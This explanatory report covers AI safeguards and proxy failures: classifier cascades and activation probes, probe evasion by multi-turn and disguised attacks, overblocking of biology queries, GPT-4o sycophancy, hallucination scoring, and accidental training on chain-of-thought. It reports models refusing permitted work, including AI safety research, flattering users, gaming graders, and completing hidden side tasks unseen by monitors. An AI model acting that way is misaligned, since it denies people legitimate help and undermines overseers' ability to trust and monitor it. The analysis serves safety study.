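The second step was a *cascade*. A classifier about a third the size screened all traffic and passed roughly 10% of it to the larger one. The small classifier could flag traffic readily, because a false alarm only led to a second check. Computing costs fell by a factor of 5.4, but much of the saving came from a newer version of the larger classifier with a more efficient processing pipeline, which would have cut costs by a factor of 3 on its own.

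In the third step, Anthropic replaced the small classifier with an *activation probe*, a very small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal numerical states. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the final decision combined both scores. The combination worked better than either classifier alone because the two tended to make different mistakes. Anthropic measured the refusal rate in December 2025 in a *shadow deployment*, a trial in which the system ran on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic but its decisions didn't affect users. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* (2026), Anthropic put the upgraded system into use earlier in 2026.

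Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a 40-fold reduction in computing, measured against the computationally intensive intermediate system. Compared with the last generation, the reduction is about 29-fold, which is still large. The paper estimates that the remaining overhead would be roughly 1% if the system guarded Claude Opus 4.0. That is consistent with the earlier figure, since 3.5% of the last generation's 23.7% overhead is about 0.8%.

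The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic describes the new rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, but the 0.38% figure is statistically uncertain. The drop is about 32% from the last-generation system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, which refused 0.073% of production queries. The production version also refuses slightly more queries than the two-stage cascade did.

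The evidence on robustness is weaker still, because it depends on a single failure. If the production version failed as often as the last generation, testers would find about four serious failures in 198,000 attempts on average, but they would still find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The results favour the new system, but the evidence that it costs less to run is much stronger than the evidence that it is more robust.

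### Production probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind has also put probes into its Gemini products to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes what went wrong in the process.

As a language model processes a prompt, it turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to give the token a score. It averages the scores over the whole prompt and flags the prompt if the average is above a threshold. Developers train the weights on prompts already marked harmful or harmless.

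The probe needs little extra computation because the model has to calculate the activations anyway. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. Kramár and colleagues found that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier.

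Early probes for Gemini failed when they moved from short training prompts to the very long inputs the model accepts, such as whole codebases. The long harmless prompts in the tests averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The simplest probe averages over all the tokens, so a hundred harmful ones in an input of that size make up about 0.01% of the average and barely change the score. Some versions that used only the highest-scoring tokens flagged harmless inputs instead, because a very long input almost always contains something that looks suspicious by itself.

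| Classifier | Attacks missed, short prompts | Attacks missed, long prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Highest-token probe (one version) | 9.5% | 0% | 82.1% | 38.14% |
| Rolling-window probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

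The rolling-window probe, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests, was a compromise between the two. It calculates a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest one. One odd token is not enough to trigger it, but it can still detect a short harmful passage within a long harmless one. Anthropic's probe similarly averages scores over 16 neighbouring tokens during training. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that writes and tests programs, found another design that worked about as well.

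Training a probe directly on long prompts also solved the problem, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The activations for inputs of up to a million tokens didn't fit in the chips' memory, so the researchers had to keep moving data in and out. Every new design needs another round of training, so this affects how quickly a team can improve a safeguard.

In their main results, Kramár and colleagues found slightly lower weighted errors for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro than for any probe. These results don't support their claim that one probe outperformed all the language models they tested. The better argument for probes is that they cost less. A cascade that used Flash only when the probe's result was uncertain made fewer errors than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

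Probes are inexpensive to run but unreliable against determined attackers. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks disguised by another model. Flash missed 14% and 21%, respectively. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the defence. Their findings still informed the probes that Google deployed, which makes sense if a probe is one of several layers of protection.

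### How many harmless requests a small error rate blocks

A refusal rate of 0.05% sounds negligible, but harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter catches 95 of those. These are invented figures, since companies rarely publish the real ones. The number of harmless requests the filter blocks depends on its false-alarm rate:

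| False-alarm rate | Harmless requests blocked per day | Share of blocked requests that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 44% | 4.4 million | 0.002% |
| 0.38% | 38,000 | 0.25% |
| 0.05% | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 49% |

The first three rates come from Anthropic's successive systems. Those for the prototype and the latest system slightly overstate false alarms because they include some refusals of harmful requests. Even at 0.05%, about 98% of the people the filter stops have done nothing wrong, so a single refusal is very poor evidence that a user meant harm. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000 for half of the refusals to be correct.

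By the same calculation, a probe that flagged 5.5% of this traffic would refuse about 550,000 requests a day if it acted alone. In a cascade, the probe only sends those requests for a second check, and nearly all of those users get their answer.

False alarms also affect some topics more than others. If 1% of the requests concern biology or chemistry and all 5,000 false alarms fall on them, the filter refuses one in 20 of those requests. A chemistry teacher might stop using the product as a result, though the average user would never notice the refusals.

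Developers have to decide how many false alarms they will accept to catch one more attack. Kramár and colleagues gave a percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a percentage point of missed attacks. At the invented volume above, a percentage point of false alarms is 100,000 harmless requests, and a percentage point of missed attacks is one attack. Under this weighting, one missed attack therefore counts as much as 10,000 false alarms, even though the weighting appears to favour avoiding false alarms.

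### Delay, lost capability and upkeep

If a filter is still too crude when a model is ready, a company can postpone the release or launch with a filter that blocks too much. Anthropic did the latter with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology queries because waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed general access by weeks or months. The system sends a blocked query to a less capable Claude model, so the user gets a weaker answer instead of none. The day after the launch, Understanding AI found that the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch to the less capable model.

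IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic had said fewer than 5% of sessions would be affected. The DeepLearning.AI article *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis recorded the switch on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Fable 5's score on that index therefore combined two models' work. Another tester, Vals AI, saw refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. These results measure lost capability more directly than a refusal rate does, because they identify the kinds of work customers can no longer do with the model.

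Some of the loss was temporary. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the biology rules with expert advice, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, the August update reduced the biology switches by about 85%, so Anthropic evidently considered most of the blocked queries safe to answer.

The remaining false refusals will be harder to remove. Fable 5 still didn't answer questions on virology, toxicology or molecular design after the update, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists and drug developers couldn't yet use it for their research. Someone making a live vaccine has to grow the same pathogen that a weapon might use, so even a better classifier can't always tell from the request which purpose it serves. Anthropic proposes giving vetted researchers separate access, which would replace some of the false refusals with the work of checking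 who people are.

Anthropic had also planned to weaken Fable 5's answers about developing advanced AI models without telling the user. A day after the launch, following strong criticism from researchers, it switched to a visible downgrade. Outsiders would have found it almost impossible to measure how much a hidden downgrade weakened the answers.

Anthropic has been working on Fable 5's safeguards since before the launch. In the month before release, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the cybersecurity safeguards. Three days after release, the US government restricted access to the model because Amazon researchers had reported a way around the safeguards. Anthropic suspended the model for all users until 1 July and trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests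 during routine coding, so false alarms became more frequent for programmers a few weeks before they became less frequent for biology questions.

These checks run on every request to Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's support pages. They may now need little computing power, but the labour is harder to reduce. A probe reads the activations of one model, so developers have to train and test a new probe whenever they replace that model.

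## User ratings and benchmark scores as stand-ins for the goal

A company can easily count the requests a safeguard blocks, but it is much harder to tell whether an answer was honest or whether a conversation left the user better off. Developers therefore use a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for their actual goal. For chat assistants, the usual proxies are user ratings and benchmark scores. Both often rise when a model improves, but they can also rise when it gets worse in ways they don't measure.

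### How GPT-4o learned to please

OpenAI published two accounts of the sycophantic GPT-4o update within a week of completing its rollout on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI, the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. Many of them had begun to ask it for deeply personal advice, a use that OpenAI admitted had not been a primary focus.

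OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the published rules for how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. But the company did not carry that aim over into the numbers it used for training and testing.

The update added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, the researcher Nathan Lambert (2025) wonders who regularly clicks it and suspects that thumbs-ups are linked to answers that merely keep people engaged.

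OpenAI's accounts don't explain how it turned the ratings into a reward. Lambert infers that OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict ratings from single answers rather than pairs. He also infers that GPT-4o over-optimised against this reward model, as the language models did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. His explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. He quotes John Schulman, a co-author of those experiments, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Users know what they wanted, whereas InstructGPT's contractors often had to guess what other people wanted, but users are also the people the model flatters.

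### An invented example of two reward signals

The numbers here are invented. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while user approval gives them 0.2 and 0.9. The main reward counts in full and approval has a weight of w, so the totals are:

Honest answer: 1.0 + 0.2w

Flattering answer: 0.6 + 0.9w

The flattering answer wins when 0.7w is greater than 0.4, or w is above about 0.57. At that point the main reward still makes up about 64% of the total weight.

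| Weight on approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 1.06 | 0.87 |
| 0.57 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 0.6 | 1.12 | 1.14 |
| 1.0 | 1.20 | 1.50 |

With the same numbers, two changes that look harmless separately can fail together. Suppose each effectively adds 0.3 to the weight on approval. The honest answer still scores comfortably higher with either change alone, but with both, the flattering answer scores 0.02 higher and training pushes the model towards it. This fits OpenAI's early assessment of the update. The company has not published the actual weights, and it also saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, so the real interaction was probably more complicated.

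### Why the release tests looked good

The automated tests on stored questions covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. OpenAI describes them as a proxy for how useful a model is, and none specifically tracked sycophancy. The A/B tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and usage patterns. OpenAI had just trained the model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so measuring them again only checked whether the training had worked. A model that had learned to flatter would do well on the A/B tests.

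An A/B test is good evidence of what people like during a short trial, but it provides little evidence about harms that people enjoy or that build up over months. OpenAI conceded in its first account that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

That left the expert testers, whose warning was vague. OpenAI had not told them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI set their doubts aside because the users in the trial had liked the model. Lambert estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check, and he writes that researchers and engineers habitually trust what they can measure over a gut feeling. He adds that models that feel odd are common, and that it can be very hard to say what is wrong with them. This makes the decision easier to understand,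 but OpenAI could still have delayed the launch to investigate what the testers had noticed.

OpenAI admits in its account that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the deployment process, so the findings could not stop the update. Lambert notes that there was also published research on sycophancy. The missing step was a fairly modest one: turning some of this knowledge into a test that could block a launch.

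Lambert reports that some respected people in AI believed OpenAI had made the model sycophantic on purpose. He disagrees, partly because people who train model behaviour at several laboratories told him they were not thinking about user retention. Their word is weak evidence, since they would be unlikely to admit otherwise, but rewarding the model for approval and then testing it for approval is enough to explain what happened without assuming bad intent.

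### What OpenAI promised to change

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process. It also said it would block launches over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even if the only evidence was a proxy measurement or a tester's judgement. It planned to give hands-on testing more weight and add an "alpha" phase for volunteers. The company also said it would announce subtle updates, which it had not done in April because it expected users to notice little difference.

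OpenAI's promise to let human judgement block a launch addresses the April failure most directly, but it is also the hardest for outsiders to check, because the company did not say what score, or how many worried testers, would be enough to block one. OpenAI also planned to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily in its feedback. This is a better proxy than a thumbs-up, but some people might be satisfied for years with an assistant that always agrees with them.

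Researchers have since made sycophancy easier to measure. Anthropic's August 2026 study included sycophancy among ten kinds of misbehaviour and scored possible fixes automatically. Such testing protects users only if a company also tests the finished model and acts on a bad result.

### Why language models make things up

OpenAI's written rules also conflict with the usual measurements on hallucination. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) notes that the Model Spec ranks admitting uncertainty above giving confident information that may be wrong. Most benchmarks give a score of zero to both an admission of uncertainty and a wrong answer.

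In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that this scoring helps hallucinations persist. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. A revised version appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

The first part is a theorem about pre-training. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors, and the language model's own probabilities decide which ones to accept. Kalai and colleagues proved that

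error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid responses, |E| is the number of plausible wrong ones, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from being *calibrated*, meaning that they match real frequencies. Pre-training tends to make δ small.

If a birthday never appears in the training data, the model gives each of 365 dates the same probability, so it accepts none of them and is wrong about the valid half of the test. The formula then gives 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, which is also how often a blind guess would be wrong. A related theorem implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a pre-trained model should invent at least about 20% of birthdays. It should rarely be wrong about capital cities, which appear many times.

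The theorem assumes training data without errors, so real models could do worse. But it doesn't make hallucination inevitable, because a model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it is unsure. The second part of the argument is about why this hasn't fully worked.

### How accuracy scores reward guessing

Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero. A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know". A model that guesses birthdays at random will be right about once in 365 attempts, so it will outscore a model that answers "I don't know".

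Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions. The last row is calculated from their figures:

| Result | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Correct minus wrong | −4.8 | −56.2 |

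Accuracy ranks o4-mini above GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, but its error rate rose to 76.7%. Only about 9% of its extra answers were correct, so it had generally been right to abstain.

Developers use benchmark scores to choose data, training methods and models. A method that reduces hallucination by making a model abstain also tends to lower its accuracy, so the method can appear to make the model worse. In mid-2025 Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA (difficult science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades chat answers out of ten, and under its instructions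 an honest "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A correct answer still earns one point, and an abstention earns zero. If a model has a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

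which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3. (The 2025 preprint misprints it as 2.) A model that is 80% sure then expects 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points and should answer. One that is 70% sure expects 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 and should abstain.

| Threshold t | Penalty | Expected score if 60% sure | Expected score if 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
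| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Some school exams have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues add the idea that the question itself should state the penalty, an approach they call an *open rubric*, because the right level of caution depends on the situation. For example, an invented acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift. They also want the main benchmarks to adopt this scoring, since few people look at separate hallucination tests when they rank models.

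Researchers tested a simple remedy for hallucination on four frontier models. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained.

| Model | Accuracy, without → with remedy | Score with a stated penalty of 1, without → with remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
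| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the remedy for all four models, while one who used the penalty would adopt it for all of them. The penalty favoured the remedy even when the question didn't mention the penalty, but mentioning it helped the models adjust. Without the remedy, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the question didn't mention the penalty and 0.18 when it did.

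Kalai and colleagues also report that the remedy improved accuracy when the question stated that errors carried no penalty. In that condition, however, they used a different version of the remedy, which chose the better of two answers and never abstained. The experiment covers only the choice between two scores, and doesn't show that a company would ship the better-scoring system, which needs several model calls for every question.

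### Objections

In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject the view that scoring causes language models' false answers. They argue that a transformer, the type of neural network behind these models, always continues a pattern of words and has no internal way to detect when it departs from the facts. They conclude that better scoring can change the style of the answers but not the cause of the errors. They propose an external program that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and forces the model to abstain if the claim fails. They report that it prevented all false answers in their tests.

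The SimpleQA results are evidence against the strong form of this objection. GPT-5-mini declined most of the questions, mainly those it would have got wrong, and changed its behaviour when the instructions changed. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model can learn abstention as another pattern of words. That may be enough for users if the model abstains at the right times. Their doubt that incentives could ever remove the problem is better supported. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four frontier models scored below zero without the remedy, so they would have scored higher by never answering. An external check can offer more certainty, but only about the facts it stores.

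Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, supports new benchmark scoring but considers it insufficient, because benchmarks mostly influence which models developers select, while the reward used in training acts on the model directly. In an experiment he cites by Yin and colleagues, reinforcement learning on school mathematics made models more likely to call tools they didn't have, although the training involved no tools. Ravikumar attributes this to the models having learned to always produce an answer. He also cites a study by Kirichenko and colleagues in which training for reasoning made models 24% worse at abstaining on average, though this figure comes from only two pairs of models. If he is right, a company could use a well-designed benchmark and still train its model to guess.

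Abstention can also become a proxy that developers push too far. *KGHaluBench* (2026) tested models' knowledge of people, places and other entities, and GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both matched the facts in 38.8% of cases, but Llama abstained more and had a hallucination rate of 30.0%, compared with 58.7% for Gemma. Most users would probably prefer Llama, but they would have little use for a model that declined every question.

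Rewarding a model for abstaining can make it abstain too often. *KARL* (2026) reports that several existing methods for rewarding abstention significantly reduced accuracy, and that in one setting a model quickly learned to abstain every time. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), abstaining counted as a wrong answer, and some models exploited rewards for accurate statements of confidence by abstaining to be wrong on purpose. These are problems with the design of the rewards more than reasons to keep right-or-wrong scoring. Models trained with KARL's own method gained about as much accuracy as those trained with right-or-wrong rewards, while abstaining far more often. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstention reduced wrong answers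 without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that real users rarely state how confident they want a model to be, so a model that follows penalties well in a test may still misjudge the stakes in an ordinary conversation. Three categories can't adequately describe a long answer with one false detail, or a reply that begins "I would guess".

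### Whether benchmarks have adopted the penalty

Some benchmarks now penalize wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the testing company Artificial Analysis, cites the 2025 preprint and introduces a benchmark of 6,000 questions that subtracts a point for each wrong answer. Its instructions tell the model that abstaining is better than being wrong, which is less precise than stating the penalty. Only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8 out of 100, although Grok 4 and GPT-5 each answered more questions correctly. A model that abstained on every question would have come fourth, which Jackson and colleagues list as a weakness of the score. Kalai and colleagues note that Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 also uses a net score of correct answers minus wrong ones.

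However, they wanted changes to the headline scores people use to rank models, not just separate tests, and those scores have only partly changed. Artificial Analysis included AA-Omniscience in version 4.0 of its Intelligence Index, a widely quoted ranking, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the test among the nine in version 5.0.1. Ravikumar wrote in September 2026 that the dominant benchmarks still gave no credit for abstaining, but the four he tabulates date from 2019 to 2021, and none is in the current index.

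In version 5.0, according to Sebastian Raschka, AA-Omniscience counts for 15% of the total, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucinations. Guessing no longer always raises a model's score. Suppose a model gets 40% of the questions right, gets 30% wrong and declines the rest. If the index still defines hallucination as Jackson and colleagues did, one more wrong answer lowers this model's score about 1.4 times as much as one more correct answer raises it. Answering a question therefore raises its expected score only when the answer has more than about a 59% chance of being right.

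## Errors in large training pipelines

A better scoring rule or training method helps users only if the company's code applies it. Anthropic tries not to base rewards on a model's chain of thought (its written reasoning), because doing so makes the reasoning less reliable evidence of what the model is doing. Anthropic has stated this rule publicly but has still broken it by accident in several models, which weakened the safeguard.

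### How the reasoning reached the reward

In the first known case, a misunderstanding led Anthropic to expose the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, to the training signal. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a post by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, attributes this to unclear priorities about whether to avoid such training at all. The confusion surfaced when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked about it while reviewing Anthropic's risk report on the model. Anthropic says the review supported changes to training meant to make its models' reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor.

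In December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, clarifying that it had continued not to train on the chain of thought. Two separate errors then affected its successor, Claude Opus 4.6. According to Redwood Research, the smaller error exposed the chain of thought in fewer than one in 10,000 training samples, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic reported this error in the Opus 4.6 system card in February 2026.

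The other error was much larger. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (7 April 2026) describes how it affected Claude Mythos Preview, a model available only to a small group of partners. In reinforcement learning, a model practises in *environments*, which are simulated tasks with code that scores each attempt, or episode. In some environments, a technical error gave the scoring code access to the model's reasoning. This happened in about 8% of Mythos Preview's episodes, all of which involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, or a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

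Anthropic doesn't say when the error entered its code or when staff found it. It lasted through the training of three models, and Anthropic disclosed it about two months after the Opus 4.6 system card. Redwood argues the company should have reworked its process when it found the smaller error. A rework at that point might have come too late for part of Mythos Preview's training, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model says staff began using an early version on 24 February. The Mythos Preview card mentions only an incident that could have influenced how the model uses its reasoning, and refers readers to the risk update for details.

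### What the exposure may have changed

Anthropic says it doesn't know whether the error significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. The effect depends largely on what the scoring code did with the reasoning text. Code that only checks whether a spreadsheet has the right totals would ignore the reasoning, so exposure would make no difference. But in some cases the reasoning also reached preference models, which evaluate a response more broadly and could have lowered the score because of something in the reasoning.

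The tests don't settle whether the training error made Mythos Preview better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. In SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of the attempts in which it wrote long chains of thought, compared with about 0% for earlier models. Anthropic treats this as a modest but notable rise in the model's control over its reasoning. The error alone can't explain the rise, because Opus 4.6 was trained with the same error. Mythos Preview is also far more capable in general, which may have contributed. A second, similar test showed no clear change.

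Anthropic also replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase and found no loss of performance, so the model wasn't hiding information in its exact wording. This test can't detect reasoning the model never wrote down, though. In a small number of training episodes, Anthropic found signs in the model's internal activity that it was considering how a grader would score its work, but its written reasoning didn't mention this. Nobody has shown that the error caused this either.

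Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic's models put considerably less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's do. He doubts the accidents are the main reason. Claude sometimes does its thinking in the visible answer, which training is supposed to grade, and the habits it learns there may carry over to the chain of thought.

Anthropic's errors also included some in monitoring, evaluation and security. The company concluded that its errors posed no significant safety risk in a model of this ability, but that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. Redwood Research mostly agrees about the present risk. It notes that Anthropic's argument for the model's safety relied little on readable reasoning, and it thinks the company takes more care over the safeguards it does rely on. Redwood's main objection is that safety assessments of later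 models will be untrustworthy if a company can't be confident that training went according to plan.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have answered Redwood's post directly, but it returned to the subject in its August 2026 risk report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) lists the exposure alongside other problems from Anthropic's report, including direct training on misaligned behaviour during a production run.

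### The same error at OpenAI

OpenAI uses chains of thought to detect reward hacking and other misbehaviour, including in agents its own staff use. It aims to avoid putting strong optimisation pressure directly on the chains of thought, and Redwood, in a post on Anthropic, praised it for apparently succeeding. OpenAI then built a system to detect this kind of training automatically, ran it on past training runs and found that some of its graders had been reading the chains of thought too.

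Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses OpenAI's account of accidentally grading its models' reasoning during training. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no easily measured difference between the scores its graders gave with and without the reasoning. Its measure of how well a monitor can follow a model's reasoning also stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also retrained another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, without the error and got a similar result, which is better evidence than Anthropic has published about Mythos Preview.

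Redwood's reviewer wrote that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the error had caused. The remaining concern is about effects too rare for OpenAI's measurements to detect. If a model mentioned a harmful goal in one of every 1,000 affected episodes, and the grader gave it a lower score each time, only 15 episodes in a million would be involved (the review misplaces a decimal point and gives ten times as many). The average scores would hardly move, but a very large training run could still teach the model to stop mentioning the goal. The reviewer thought it unlikely (perhaps 3%) that the error had suppressed such statements.

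OpenAI also tested how much training it takes to change a model's reasoning. All but one of the experiments exposed more samples than any affected product's training had, and the properties OpenAI measured didn't change substantially. Rare admissions of bad intentions might change more quickly, so the reviewer asked for experiments on those admissions. The public can't check some of the evidence, because OpenAI keeps the scale of its reinforcement learning secret.

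Fixing an error in the code doesn't necessarily remove its effects. Anthropic began Mythos Preview's training with transcripts from earlier Claude models, and OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of old ones. A behavior that one model learned by accident can therefore pass to later models. Developers that have reported no such error may not have looked for one, since OpenAI found its own only after building a tool to detect it.

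### Faults between the tested model and the user

An error in training changes the model before the final tests. An error in the serving system can change the answers afterwards, even though the model itself is the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults in August and September 2025:

| Fault | Began | Models affected | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
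| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Worse answers |
| Misconfigured servers | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, errors in code |
| Compiler bug | 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | Most likely next token sometimes dropped |

The first fault sent ordinary requests to servers set up for very long prompts. It initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% two days later. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Some had a much worse experience than others because the system tended to send a user's later messages to the same server.

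The third fault's history goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that Claude occasionally lost the most probable next token on one type of chip. Different steps of the calculation used different numerical precision, so they could produce different results for which token was most probable. Engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. That bug then began to affect users, and the same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next.

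Anthropic had tested its changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, and had first tried them on small groups of users. These tests didn't show the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy controls also limited which conversations engineers could read. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic didn't start investigating until late in the month. It deployed a fix for the first fault on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began.

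Anthropic describes these as quality problems, and the postmortem reports no safety failure. But the company runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, each with its own adjustments, so even a thorough safety test on one may not reflect the answers users get from another. The same sort of fault could affect an activation probe, since it reads numbers that the serving system calculates.

### Technical debt in machine learning

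Programmers use the term *technical debt* for the future cost of quick fixes and untidy code. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), D. Sculley and colleagues at Google argued that machine learning is especially prone to it, because a system's behaviour depends on its data and settings as well as its code. They summarised this as "changing anything changes everything". The paper predates today's chat assistants, but its main points apply to them.

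Parts of a system can depend on each other without anyone knowing. The December workaround is one example. Another is the GPT-4o update, in which changes that looked beneficial separately caused problems when combined. Safety measures can interfere with each other in the same way. In testing, Anthropic's monitor for reward hacking during training missed one hack because an inoculation prompt had described the behaviour as permissible. An imbalance between two of Anthropic's safety datasets also made a model refuse requests for help with AI safety research.

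Sculley and colleagues also warned about settings, which engineers often check less carefully than code. One of Anthropic's serving faults was a configuration mistake. Another came from a precision problem caused by a compiler option that was on by default.

Finally, a large system can have nobody responsible for all of its code. Redwood Research suspects that many groups at Anthropic were building training environments in parallel, that any group could expose the reasoning by mistake, and that nobody had the job of checking all the environments. This would explain how Anthropic could state the rule clearly and still break it, but Redwood calls it wild speculation and Anthropic hasn't confirmed it.

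### Checks that would catch these errors

The simplest check is to read a random selection of what the scoring code receives. Redwood suggests 100 samples. If the samples are independent, the chance of finding an exposed chain of thought depends on how common the error is:

| Share of samples exposed | Chance of finding one in 100 samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (Mythos Preview) | 99.98% | 36 |
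| 1.5% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 78% | 199 |
| 0.01% (upper limit for the first Opus 4.6 error) | 1% | About 30,000 |

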